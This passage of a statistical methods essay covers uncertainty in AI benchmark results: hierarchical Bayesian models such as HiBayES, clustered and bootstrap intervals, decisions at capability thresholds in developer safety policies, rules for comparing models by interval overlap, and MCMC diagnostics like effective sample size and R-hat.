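Suppose we estimate from the other items that μ is about 1 and σ about 2. If the model fails its only attempt at an item, the item's estimated pass rate is 0.40. After five failures in five attempts, the estimate is 0.15. One success in one attempt gives 0.78, and five successes in five attempts give 0.91. The estimates start near the population average and move towards the item's own record as attempts accumulate. Statisticians call the pull towards the average *shrinkage*.

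The same fit gives both kinds of accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the analyst averages the θᵢ in each posterior draw. For generalized accuracy, they average the pass rate over the distribution of item effects. Simply converting μ back to a probability would be a mistake. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, an item of average difficulty has a pass rate of 0.73, but the average pass rate over all items is 0.65, because pass rates fall further below 0.73 on hard items than they can rise above it on easy ones.

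The item effects are also useful in themselves. Using their statistical model, Keller and colleagues found that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 AI models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the AI models. NIST suggests using such estimates to look for faulty questions.

This simple model doesn't strictly need MCMC, even though it has 102 unknowns for a 100-item benchmark. For fixed μ and σ, the items are independent, so the 100-dimensional integral over the item parameters splits into 100 one-dimensional integrals that a computer can evaluate quickly. MCMC becomes more useful when the statistical model also includes overlapping effects for several AI models, domains or graders.

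### HiBayES and its three use cases

The UK AI Security Institute developed a framework and software package for fitting models of this kind by MCMC. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to get reliable intervals even from fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The paper reports 95% HDIs and lists convergence checks for the chains.

Their first use case estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance in coding and reasoning, with one attempt per item. Each domain has its own pass rate, whose log-odds are drawn from a shared normal distribution. The posterior mean is 0.47 for coding, with an HDI of 0.44 to 0.49, and 0.84 for reasoning, with an HDI of 0.83 to 0.85.

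Luettgau and colleagues observe that the conventional standard errors are "much narrower" than the HDIs and warn that they could lead to overconfidence. But their comparison sets one standard error against a 95% interval. A conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. Using the posterior means as the observed scores gives:

| Domain | Items | One standard error each side | Conventional 95% interval | 95% HDI |
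|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,257 | 0.456 to 0.484 | 0.442 to 0.498 | 0.44 to 0.49 |
| Reasoning | 6,768 | 0.836 to 0.844 | 0.831 to 0.849 | 0.83 to 0.85 |

The conventional intervals nearly match the HDIs, as they should with this much data. The example gives no evidence that standard methods understate the uncertainty about either domain.

Pooling all 8,025 answers gives an overall score of about 0.78, which is closer to the reasoning score because there are five times as many reasoning items as coding items. The hierarchical model puts the overall score midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues are right that pooling lets the larger benchmark dominate, but an evaluator can fix this without a Bayesian model by averaging the two domain scores, which gives about 0.655 with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.014.

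HiBayES reports a far wider interval for the overall score that spans both domains. It is wider because the model treats coding and reasoning as two examples from a larger population of domains. The reader may want to know about that population, but two examples provide very little information about it, so the priors strongly influence the width. The ±0.014 interval describes only the average of these two domains.

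The second use case compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. On DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems, the HDIs are 0.34 to 0.40 and 0.47 to 0.53. On the 3,270 yes/no questions of BoolQ, they are 0.75 to 0.78 and 0.80 to 0.83. GPT-4o did better on both, and conventional *t*-tests found the same. Conventional 95% intervals centred on the same values agree with all four HDIs to two decimals. (The framework also infers differences from whether HDIs overlap, which is a separate issue from their width.)

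The third use case has less data per item and more structure. Four models attempted each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, about ten times per configuration. Two of the models, o1 and o3-mini, ran at several levels of reasoning effort. Luettgau and colleagues call this a low-data setting, which is true of each task, though the full dataset contains 11,650 observations.

Most tasks had success rates near 0 or 1. A binomial model without enough variation between tasks fits such data badly, so Luettgau and colleagues add a Beta distribution:

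θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

Here p is the pass rate that the statistical model predicts from the task's difficulty and the level of reasoning effort, and φ controls how closely the individual rates cluster around p. With p = 0.5 and φ = 0.5, for example, the distribution is U-shaped, with most rates near 0 or 1. This *Beta-binomial* model did better than the plain binomial one on WAIC, which estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data.

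More reasoning effort improved o3-mini's results at all three difficulty levels and o1's on easy and medium tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, the HDIs for the effect of reasoning effort included zero. But those two models ran only without reasoning, so their data can't be used to estimate the effect. Their HDIs mostly reflect the prior, and a reader who saw only the plot might wrongly conclude that effort made no difference.

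### Clustered errors, bootstraps and models without MCMC

An evaluator can account for much of the same structure without computing a posterior. For repeated attempts, Miller averages the attempts at each item, then divides the standard deviation of the n averages by √n to get the standard error. This treats the items as independent units.

Items can also come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences. It adds a term to the usual variance for every pair of items in the same group. The term is positive if the two scores are both above or both below the average, so the standard error grows when a model tends to pass or fail whole groups. On DROP, a reading test, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats mathematics problems in several languages,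 it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. It hardly changed on RACE-H, another reading test.

Clustered standard errors work best with many groups. For smaller studies, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* adapts the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals. (The latter is a simplified Wilson interval that adds two successes and two failures to the data.) Its adjustment divides the number of observations by the *design effect*:

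1 + ρ(K − 1)

where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. In the example with 100 items and five attempts each, ρ is one third and the design effect is 2.33, so the 500 attempts count as 214 independent ones. A further correction allows for the small number of groups. In simulations with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, the Agresti–Coull interval had 93.0% coverage with the first adjustment and 94.7% with both.

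Analysts can also compute intervals with a bootstrap, and the result depends on what they resample. A *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole groups and keeps their contents. A *hierarchical bootstrap* resamples the groups and then the observations within each one. D'Oro and colleagues tested several versions in simulations based on their phone-app data. Resampling attempts alone produced 95% intervals that contained the true score only 17% of the time. Also resampling configurations raised the coverage to 56%, and adding tasks raised it to 95%. They never resample the 15 apps, so their interval describes performance on new tasks within those apps, not on apps outside the benchmark.

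The hierarchical bootstrap can also produce intervals that are too wide. An item's average already varies because of chance in its attempts, so redrawing the attempts counts part of that variation twice. In the 100-item example, this makes the interval about 11% too wide. The excess shrinks as the number of attempts per item grows. This fits the simulations of nested texts, where the hierarchical bootstrap was overly conservative with three texts per person and accurate with 30. The cluster bootstrap instead gave intervals that were too narrow, with coverage below 90% when there were 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people.

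Neither version automatically handles items that several models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) resamples 53 runners and then the cases within each. According to the paper, this corrects for the main source of dependence but doesn't fully account for the cases the runners share.

Hierarchical models don't require MCMC either. An analyst can use maximum likelihood, which finds the values of μ and σ that make the data most probable after averaging over the item effects. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fitted mixed models in R to repeated answers to the same prompts and reported conventional 95% intervals. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, used maximum likelihood for its main accuracy results and fitted a Bayesian version by MCMC wherever the first analysis found no effect.

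Likelihood methods are less reliable when there are few items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* warns that GLMMs are hard to fit to small samples. It also notes that Keller and colleagues analyse only pass/fail data and acknowledge that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method. A Bayesian prior makes small-sample fits more stable by supplying information the data lack.

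### The ICML 2026 comparison

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares naive confidence intervals, a bootstrap over items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. It applies them to question-answering benchmarks in two use cases and to an agent benchmark in a third, where it also varies the amount of data.

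The methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates that could make models look significantly different when they were not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchy, but its estimates shifted substantially when the amount of data changed. The Bayesian models were less biased on the question-answering benchmarks and the most stable on the agent benchmark. Their estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

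This is good evidence that the Bayesian estimates are more stable, which matters to an institute that can run only a few attempts per task, but it is weaker evidence that they are closer to the truth. Shrinkage makes estimates stable by design, and even a method that always returned 0.5 would be perfectly stable. Showing that the intervals are better would require testing their coverage in simulations, as D'Oro and colleagues did for the bootstrap. The bias result also depends on the target, because a pooled average looks biased if every domain should count equally but is the right estimate if every item should.

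### Clusters of similar prompts

Items may be related even if nobody has labelled them as a group. Security tests, for instance, often include many variations on an attack that worked. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) looks for such groups by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The prompts tended to cluster in all 15 benchmarks or benchmark categories examined.

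Their Bayesian model treats the number of clusters as unknown, gives every prompt in a cluster the same pass rate and averages over the clusters. They fitted it by importance sampling. On four sets of attacks against two small language models, they found that conventional methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

Correcting for clustering can change how two models compare. In one set of attacks, the plain success rates were 0.31 against Mamba-2.8B and 0.21 against Pythia-2.8B, which makes Mamba look clearly more vulnerable. The clustered estimates were 0.26 and 0.24. With hand-labelled clusters, they were 0.20 for Mamba and 0.23 for Pythia, reversing the order.

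The clustered intervals are often narrower than the conventional ones, although fewer independent prompts should mean more uncertainty. For Mamba on the same attacks, the conventional interval runs from 0.22 to 0.40 and the clustered one from 0.24 to 0.28. The intervals differ because Llewellyn and colleagues estimate average accuracy over the clusters already in the benchmark, with equal weight for each, while the conventional interval allows for a new selection of prompts. An evaluator who wanted to know about new types of attack would have to add the variation between clusters, which would widen the interval.

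### When the Bayesian model changes the answer

The HiBayES results show that a hierarchical Bayesian model and a textbook formula give almost the same interval for a domain when there are a thousand or more independent items with one attempt at each. Even when correcting for clustering widens the intervals, it may not change the main conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, compares four models using 1,200 pairs of proposals in 200 groups. Resampling whole groups instead of pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

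The Bayesian model makes more difference when groups are small, and the prior then matters too. In the first HiBayES use case, the prior for the spread between domains on the log-odds scale is HalfNormal(0.1), which puts 95% of its probability on spreads below 0.2. With a spread of 0.2 around a pass rate of 0.5, nearly all domains would have pass rates between 0.40 and 0.60. Coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8 in log-odds, but that use case has thousands of items, enough to outweigh the prior. If each domain had only 20 items, with 9 successes in coding and 17 in reasoning, the same model would estimate pass rates of roughly 0.63 and 0.65, although the observed rates would be 0.45 and 0.85. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, and such a check would reveal this problem.

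A reasonable hierarchical prior can also correct the misleading interval of 0.23 to 0.44 that separate flat priors gave for a model that attempted 20 different dangerous tasks once each and failed them all. In a hierarchical model, the likelihood of those 20 failures depends only on the generalized accuracy p and equals (1 − p)²⁰, the same as for 20 failures at a single task. If the priors on μ and σ imply a roughly flat prior on p, the HDI is again close to 0 to 0.133. The data would still contain no information about σ, because one attempt per task cannot distinguish 20 nearly impossible tasks from a mix that includes a few the model can sometimes complete.

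## Judging a threshold or comparing two models with intervals

People use evaluation results to decide, for example, whether a model needs stronger safeguards or whether it is more capable than its predecessor. An interval for each model helps with both questions, but the usual ways of reading these intervals can lead to the wrong decision.

### Capability thresholds in safety policies

Some AI developers have policies that tie precautions to what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a family of three models, OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but found that none reached High in AI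 self-improvement.

Anthropic released the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, that version paired capability levels with required mitigations. Anthropic also committed to pause if it could not put the mitigations in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 followed in February 2026. A 2026 text of the policy lists capability thresholds that would call for stronger mitigations across the industry.

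Companies often describe these thresholds in words rather than as scores. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. An evaluator has to choose tasks and a pass rate that would indicate this ability, and an interval can't show whether those choices were good.

A policy that applies a threshold to the bare score can treat two models in opposite ways on nearly the same evidence. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a policy that treats a model as concerning once it answers 25% of a benchmark correctly, and ask whether 24.9% would then be harmless and 25.1% risky. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, those scores are 249 and 251 correct answers. With a flat prior, the probability that the true pass rate exceeds 25% is 0.48 for the first model and 0.54 for the second.

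### The probability of exceeding a threshold

Suppose a model attempts 30 different items once each and succeeds on nine, a score of 30%. With a flat prior, the posterior for its pass rate is Beta(10, 22). The share of that curve above 0.25 is the probability that the model exceeds the threshold:

P(θ > 0.25 | 9 successes in 30) = 0.77

The 95% HDI runs from 0.16 to 0.47, which includes the 0.25 threshold, so an evaluator who checks only whether the interval crosses the threshold would call the result inconclusive. They would say the same after five successes in 30, where the HDI is 0.07 to 0.32, even though the probability of exceeding the threshold is then only 0.18. The two results warrant very different levels of concern, and the evaluator can show this by reporting that probability for each.

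However, a flat prior already puts a probability of 0.75 above the 0.25 threshold, so the nine successes raised it only to 0.77. An evaluator who starts with a Beta(1, 3) prior, which has a mean of 0.25, gives the model a 0.42 probability of exceeding the threshold before the test and 0.70 afterwards. A report should therefore state the prior probability next to the posterior one.

### The costs of a wrong decision

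A probability of 0.77 doesn't tell a developer what to do. That depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the model exceeds the threshold, M the cost of leaving out safeguards when it does, and F the cost of adding them when it does not. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should act once p passes 0.5. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once p passes 0.1. In the 30-item example, acting is the better choice unless a false alarm is more than 3.4 times as bad as a missed danger.

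Rules based on intervals contain hidden assumptions about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed danger. A developer who adds safeguards only when the whole 95% equal-tailed interval lies above the threshold is requiring at least a 0.975 probability that the true value is above it, which makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a missed danger. Leaving out safeguards only when the whole interval lies below the threshold assumes that a missed danger is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. The same interval can support either policy, so a company should say which one it follows.

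Developers have sometimes allowed for safeguards without proof that a model had crossed a threshold. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said it had no definitive evidence that the reasoning version could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its lighter safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Neither company gave a probability in these statements. AiNews reports that Anthropic later described a "zone of ambiguity" and acknowledged that some of its policy's assumptions had not worked out as expected.

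The formula treats a pass rate of 26% as dangerous and 24% as safe, which is rarely realistic. If harm grows with the pass rate, the developer should average the harm over the posterior and compare it with the cost of safeguards. When harm is proportional to the pass rate, that average depends only on the posterior mean, here 0.31, so the width of the interval doesn't affect the decision. Uncertainty matters more when harm rises steeply at high pass rates. The developer can also test more items before deciding, if the delay is safe and inexpensive.

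### When intervals overlap

When comparing two models, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the models perform differently if their 95% HDIs do not overlap, and call the result inconclusive if the intervals overlap partially. *Don't Pass@k* similarly advises, "do not declare a winner when intervals overlap".

Requiring two models' 95% intervals not to overlap is a strict test of whether their scores differ. Suppose the scores are independent and have the same standard error, s. Each interval extends 1.96s from its centre, so the intervals separate only when the scores differ by more than 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s. But the standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²), or about 1.41s. It is less than 2s because the two errors are unlikely both to be large and in opposite directions. A 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the scores are more than 1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.77s apart. A difference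 between 2.77s and 3.92s is therefore good evidence that the models differ, even though their separate intervals overlap.

Suppose one model solves 600 of 1,000 items and another solves 650 of a different 1,000 from the same population. The intervals for their pass rates, 0.57 to 0.63 and 0.62 to 0.68, overlap. The interval for the difference is 0.008 to 0.092, and the probability that the second model is better is 0.99. If the true pass rates were 0.60 and 0.65, the two models' intervals would be separate in about 32% of such studies, while the interval for the difference would exclude zero in about 64%. For a safety team checking whether a new model is more dangerous than the last, missing an increase could be a more serious error than a false alarm.

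Statisticians have long known that two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, notes that when two independent 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.01. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no true difference.) The p-value reaches the conventional 0.05 when the intervals overlap by about half the length of one arm, which is the distance from the estimate to one end of its interval. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the inference from overlap to "not significant" among false interpretations.

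*Don't Pass@k* itself contains a better method. It divides the difference between two posterior means by √(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the posterior standard deviations, and converts the result into the probability that the ranking is correct. A ratio of 1.645 gives 95% confidence in the ranking. If the two standard deviations are equal, the 95% intervals don't separate until the ratio reaches 2.77, which gives 99.7% confidence.

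### When one interval contains another

Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent if the narrower HDI lies entirely inside the wider one. They present this as a major advantage over conventional significance tests, which cannot support a conclusion of "no difference".

The rule fails when one model has little data. Suppose the first model solves 600 of 1,000 items and the second solves 6 of 10. With flat priors, the HDIs are 0.57 to 0.63 and 0.32 to 0.84, so the models count as equivalent under the rule. But the posterior for the difference is centred close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.138, so the true difference could be about 27 percentage points either way.

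The second model would count as equivalent to the first if it solved anywhere from 4 to 8 of its 10 items. Testing it on fewer items widens its interval, which makes the two models more likely to count as equivalent. A developer who wanted to show that a new model was no more dangerous than an old one could do so by testing the new one on very few items.

The rule can also fail in the opposite direction. If one model solves 60,000 of 100,000 items and another solves 60,400, their intervals partially overlap, so the result is "inconclusive" under the rule. Yet the 95% interval for the difference extends only to 0.8 percentage points, which is strong evidence that any difference is tiny.

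### The difference, pairing and practical equivalence

An evaluator can avoid these errors by calculating the posterior of the difference. With MCMC, the evaluator subtracts the second model's pass rate from the first's in every draw, then summarises the differences. The share of differences above zero is the probability that the first model is better.

Reporting one HDI per model cannot replace this calculation, because separate intervals leave out how the two estimates vary together. *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis*, which works through a chapter of Kruschke's textbook in code, simulates two parameters with means of 0.58 and 0.42 and standard deviations of 0.1. When their correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.04, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.07 to 0.25. When the correlation is −0.9, the interval for the difference is roughly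 −0.22 to 0.54, although each parameter's own interval is unchanged.

In AI evaluation, correlation often arises because both models attempt the same items. A difficult set lowers both scores, so part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The evaluator accounts for this by pairing the results by item. Suppose the models with 600 and 650 successes had attempted the same 1,000 items. Both succeeded on 550, only the first on 50, only the second on 100, and neither on 300. The paired interval for the difference is 0.026 to 0.074, a little over half as wide as the interval of 0.008 to 0.092 for separate sets of items.

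Pairing in this way narrows the interval only for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, there is no shared error to remove.

To show that two models are equivalent, the evaluator must first say which differences are too small to matter. Kruschke calls this range the *region of practical equivalence* (ROPE). His decision rule, explained in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation*, compares this region with the HDI. The analyst accepts equivalence for practical purposes if the whole HDI lies inside the region, rejects it if the whole HDI lies outside, and otherwise makes no decision. In an example from his textbook, the region for a fair coin is a probability of heads between 0.45 and 0.55. After 490 heads in 1,000 tosses, the HDI is 0.459 to 0.521, so the coin counts as fair. After 325 heads in 500 tosses, the HDI is 0.608 to 0.691, so the analyst rejects the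 claim that the coin is fair.

Suppose an evaluator decides before testing that a difference of less than 2 percentage points between models would not matter. The three examples then give these results, using normal approximations and subtracting the first model's pass rate from the second's:

| Successes | Overlap and containment rules | 95% interval for the difference | Probability that the difference is under 2 points | Decision with the ROPE |
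|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 650 of the same 1,000 | Inconclusive | 0.026 to 0.074 | 0.007 | Different |
| 600 of 1,000 and 6 of 10 | Equivalent | −0.29 to 0.25 | 0.11 | Undecided |
| 60,000 and 60,400 of 100,000 each | Inconclusive | 0.000 to 0.008 | Above 0.999 | Equivalent |

The overlap and containment rules lead to a different conclusion from the ROPE every time. The ±2-point limits are still a judgement, and Kruschke acknowledges that no limits are uniquely correct. Wider limits make it easier to accept equivalence, so the evaluator should set them before seeing the results, based on what would matter in practice. If the report also gives the interval for the difference, readers who disagree with the limits can apply their own.

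The HDI's dependence on the scale can also change the decision. Etz, Chávez de la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, describe three siblings who test whether their hamster can recognise safe cheese. It succeeds in 32 of 47 trials, and they treat any success rate from 0.47 to 0.53 as guessing. On the probability scale, the HDI is 0.542 to 0.800, which is entirely above that range, so they can reject guessing. On the odds scale, the HDI is 1.02 to 3.61, which overlaps the equivalent range of 0.887 to 1.128, so they can't reject guessing. Changing the scale can turn acceptance or rejection into indecision, but it can't turn acceptance into rejection.

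Etz and colleagues suggest using an equal-tailed interval or reporting the posterior probability that the value lies inside the region. For the hamster, that probability is about 0.02 on every scale. This is a good argument against requiring an HDI in a report meant to support a decision.

### In defence of the overlap rules

The non-overlap rule rarely produces a false claim of difference. The standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two standard errors, whatever the correlation. Under a normal approximation, if two intervals don't overlap, the interval for the difference therefore excludes zero. Luettgau and colleagues call partial overlap "inconclusive", not proof of equality. In their comparison of GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the differences on DS-1000 and BoolQ were large enough for the intervals to separate anyway.

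The extra strictness can be useful on a leaderboard. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, tests at the 0.05 level would produce about 9.5 false differences on average. The non-overlap rule would produce about one if the estimates were independent and had equal standard errors. But the rule's strictness depends on the ratio of the standard errors. If one is ten times the other, the rule is equivalent to testing at about the 0.03 level instead of 0.006. An evaluator who wants to guard against multiple comparisons should therefore choose the level of protection deliberately.

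Convenience is a better argument for judging by overlap, because readers can compare any two models on a chart of 20 intervals, whereas a table of differences would need 190 entries. A report can also use intervals designed for this comparison. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, simulated 48 skewed distributions and found that non-overlap of 84% intervals closely matches a test at the 0.05 level, as earlier work had shown for symmetric intervals. Corotto, in *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, calls the overlap rule a myth for conventional error bars but explains how to calculate bars for which it holds, an idea that goes back to the statistician John Tukey.

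Checking whether 84% intervals overlap works only when the estimates are independent and have similar standard errors. If one standard error is ten times the other, intervals that just fail to overlap correspond to a p-value of about 0.12, so the check is too lenient. A chart of 84% intervals is still a reasonable guide to many models if the report labels it clearly and gives the interval for the difference wherever a decision depends on one pair.

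The containment rule is harder to defend. It works reasonably well when both intervals are narrow, because two values inside the wider interval can't differ by more than its width. Setting a maximum width for that interval would restrict the rule to such cases, but choosing the maximum requires deciding how large a difference is unimportant, which is the same judgement that a ROPE requires.

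## What effective sample size and R-hat check in a Bayesian computation

Intervals and probabilities computed by MCMC contain some computational error because they summarise a finite number of dependent draws. An analyst can use the chain ESS to calculate the size of this error once the chains have converged to the posterior, which R-hat helps to check.

### Autocorrelation and the Monte Carlo standard error

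Suppose a pass rate has a posterior standard deviation of σ, and the analyst estimates its posterior mean by averaging N draws. If the draws were independent, the variance of that average would be σ²/N. Successive MCMC draws usually resemble each other, so the calculation must also include the covariance of every pair of draws. Let ρ₁ be the correlation between neighbouring draws, ρ₂ the correlation between draws two steps apart, and so on. A long chain has about N pairs at each distance, and each pair enters the sum twice, which gives:

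variance of the average ≈ (σ²/N) × (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

The chain ESS is the value that makes σ²/ESS equal to this variance:

ESS = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

If ρ₁ is 0.9 and each later correlation is 0.9 times the one before, the correlations add up to 9 and the denominator is 19. Ten thousand draws are then worth about 526 independent draws.

The square root of the variance, σ/√ESS, is the *Monte Carlo standard error*. At an ESS of 400, it is σ/20, or 5% of the posterior standard deviation. For the model that succeeded on four of five attempts, the posterior standard deviation was 0.16, so the error in the posterior mean would be 0.008. Adding the two variances raises the total uncertainty only from 0.1600 to 0.1602, so an ESS of 400 is plenty for a posterior mean.

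The software estimates the correlations from the same draws. These estimates get noisier as the distance between draws grows, so the software cuts off the sum at some point. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, give a version of the formula that also counts disagreement between chains, which lowers the ESS when the chains have not mixed. The ESS can exceed the number of draws when successive draws tend to fall on opposite sides of the mean, because their errors then partly cancel.

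### Interval limits and tail-ESS

Each posterior quantity has its own effective sample size (ESS), even when all are estimated from the same draws. A chain may move quickly through the middle of a posterior but rarely visit its tails, which makes the estimated mean more precise than the interval limits. Vehtari and colleagues therefore recommend reporting one ESS for the bulk of the posterior and another for the tails.

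*Bulk-ESS* measures the effective sample size for the centre of the distribution. The software ranks the draws from all chains together, replaces each rank with the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution, and applies the ESS formula to the new values. The ranking and replacement, together called rank-normalising, prevent a few extreme draws from dominating the result.

*Tail-ESS* is the smaller of the ESS values for the 5th and 95th percentiles. For each percentile, the software marks every draw as 1 if it falls below that value and 0 otherwise, then computes the ESS of the ones and zeros.

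Even at the same ESS, an interval limit is harder to estimate than a mean, because few draws fall near it. An ESS of 400 puts the equivalent of only ten independent draws below the 2.5th percentile. If the posterior is normal, the Monte Carlo errors, as a share of the posterior standard deviation, are:

| ESS | Error in the mean | Error in a limit of a 95% equal-tailed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 27% |
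| 400 | 5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 8.4% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.7% |

Vehtari and colleagues also give a method for putting an error range around a percentile. At an ESS of 400, the value reported as the 2.5th percentile could plausibly be anywhere from the 1.6th to the 4.2nd percentile. HDI limits vary even more from one set of draws to the next, which helps explain why Kruschke asks for an ESS of 10,000.

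The error matters most when a limit is close to a decision threshold. Suppose the posterior standard deviation is 0.03 and the lower limit is 0.254, just above a safety threshold of 0.25. At an ESS of 400, the limit has a Monte Carlo error of 0.004, so a fresh set of draws could easily put it below the threshold. The evaluator can reduce this error by running the sampler longer, without testing the model again. Tail-ESS is only a rough guide to the error because it describes the 5th and 95th percentiles, while a 95% equal-tailed interval ends at the 2.5th and 97.5th. Software can also compute the ESS for those exact percentiles.

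### How split R-hat works

R-hat compares several chains that started from different places. If they have all reached the posterior, each should cover the same range, so the draws from all chains together should vary no more than the draws within one chain. The basic calculation has four steps:

1. Cut each chain in half. Four chains of 1,000 draws become eight half-chains of n = 500.
2. Calculate the variance within each half-chain and average the eight results. Call this *within*.
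3. Calculate the mean of each half-chain, then the variance of the eight means. Call this *between*.
4. Compute R-hat = √( ((n − 1)/n × within + between) / within ).

Suppose three chains have the same mean and the fourth chain's mean is one posterior standard deviation higher. If the variance within each half-chain is scaled to 1, six of the half-chain means are 0 and two are 1, so *between* is 0.214 and R-hat is 1.10. If the fourth chain's mean is only a third of a standard deviation higher, R-hat is 1.01.

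Splitting each chain in half exposes drift that the chains share. If all four climb steadily from the same starting region, their overall means agree, but each chain's second half has a higher mean than its first half.

This basic version still misses some faults. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains of 1,000 draws in which one chain had a third of the variance of the others, as if it had failed to explore the tails. In all 1,000 repetitions, the older split R-hat was well below 1.1, because it compares means and the faulty chain had the right mean. In another simulation, the chains followed a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. One chain was centered two units to the right of the others, but the older R-hat stayed very close to 1 because extreme draws inflated the variance within the chains.

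The revised R-hat rank-normalises the draws before the calculation, which solves the problem of infinite variance. The software also *folds* the draws to find chains with the wrong spread. It replaces each draw with its distance from the overall median, rank-normalises those distances and computes R-hat again. A chain that stays too close to the middle has unusually small distances, so its mean differs from those of the other chains. The reported R-hat is the larger of the two results, and it detected the faulty chain in both simulations.

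The undetected fault in the narrow chain would have had a modest effect, making a 95% interval from the four pooled chains about 6% too narrow if the posterior is normal. A chain that missed a separate region of the posterior could cause a much larger error.

### Numerical targets

Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an ESS above 400. Analysts had long accepted an R-hat of up to 1.1, a figure that goes back to work by Gelman and Rubin in 1992. But in practice, R-hat can dip below 1.1 well before the chains converge, and simulations with four chains show how much the looser limit lets through:

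| Fault | Smallest fault detected at 1.01 | Smallest fault detected at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All chains drift together | Drift makes up 2% of the variance | Drift makes up 30% of the variance |
| One chain has the wrong mean | Off by a third of a standard deviation | Off by one standard deviation |
| One chain is too narrow | Standard deviation below 3/4 of the others' | Standard deviation below 1/4 of the others' |

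R-hat and the ESS are calculated from estimated variances and correlations, which are unreliable when the draws contain little information. Vehtari and colleagues therefore want an ESS of about 50 for each half-chain, which gives the target of 400 for four chains split in half. They present the targets as a first check and expect analysts to judge whether the Monte Carlo error is small enough for their purpose.

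Luettgau and colleagues set a different ESS target for HiBayES. They ask for an R-hat close to 1, ideally 1.00, and an ESS at least as large as the number of draws per chain, such as 4,000. With four chains of 4,000 draws, four dependent draws must be worth at least one independent draw. At that minimum, the error is 1.6% of the posterior standard deviation for a mean and about 4% for an interval limit. The figure for the interval limit assumes that the ESS is as high in the tails, but the HiBayES criteria do not mention tail ESS.

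This target measures how efficiently the chains move and does not guarantee a fixed level of precision. An analyst who takes 100 draws per chain could meet it with an ESS of 100, while one who takes 100,000 would miss it with an ESS of 50,000. Low efficiency can still be a useful warning that the statistical model is badly specified, but the fixed ESS target makes more sense for judging the reported numbers.

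HiBayES users also inspect trace plots, which show the value of each chain draw by draw. In a long trace plot, the lines blur together and can hide a difference between chains. Vehtari and colleagues prefer rank plots, which rank the draws from all chains together and then show a histogram of the ranks for each chain. These histograms should be flat.

### Diagnostics from an audit of AI judges

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested whether AI judges change their rating of an answer after seeing what other AI agents said about the question. Their hierarchical model has a parameter γ for each judge. It is positive if seeing the other agents' responses raises the judge's ratings when those agents are right and lowers them when they are wrong. The main analyses used four chains of 2,000 draws. For each analysis, the report gives the worst result among the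 judges' γ parameters, including these:

| Analysis | Smallest bulk-ESS | Smallest tail-ESS | Largest R-hat |
|---|---|---|---|
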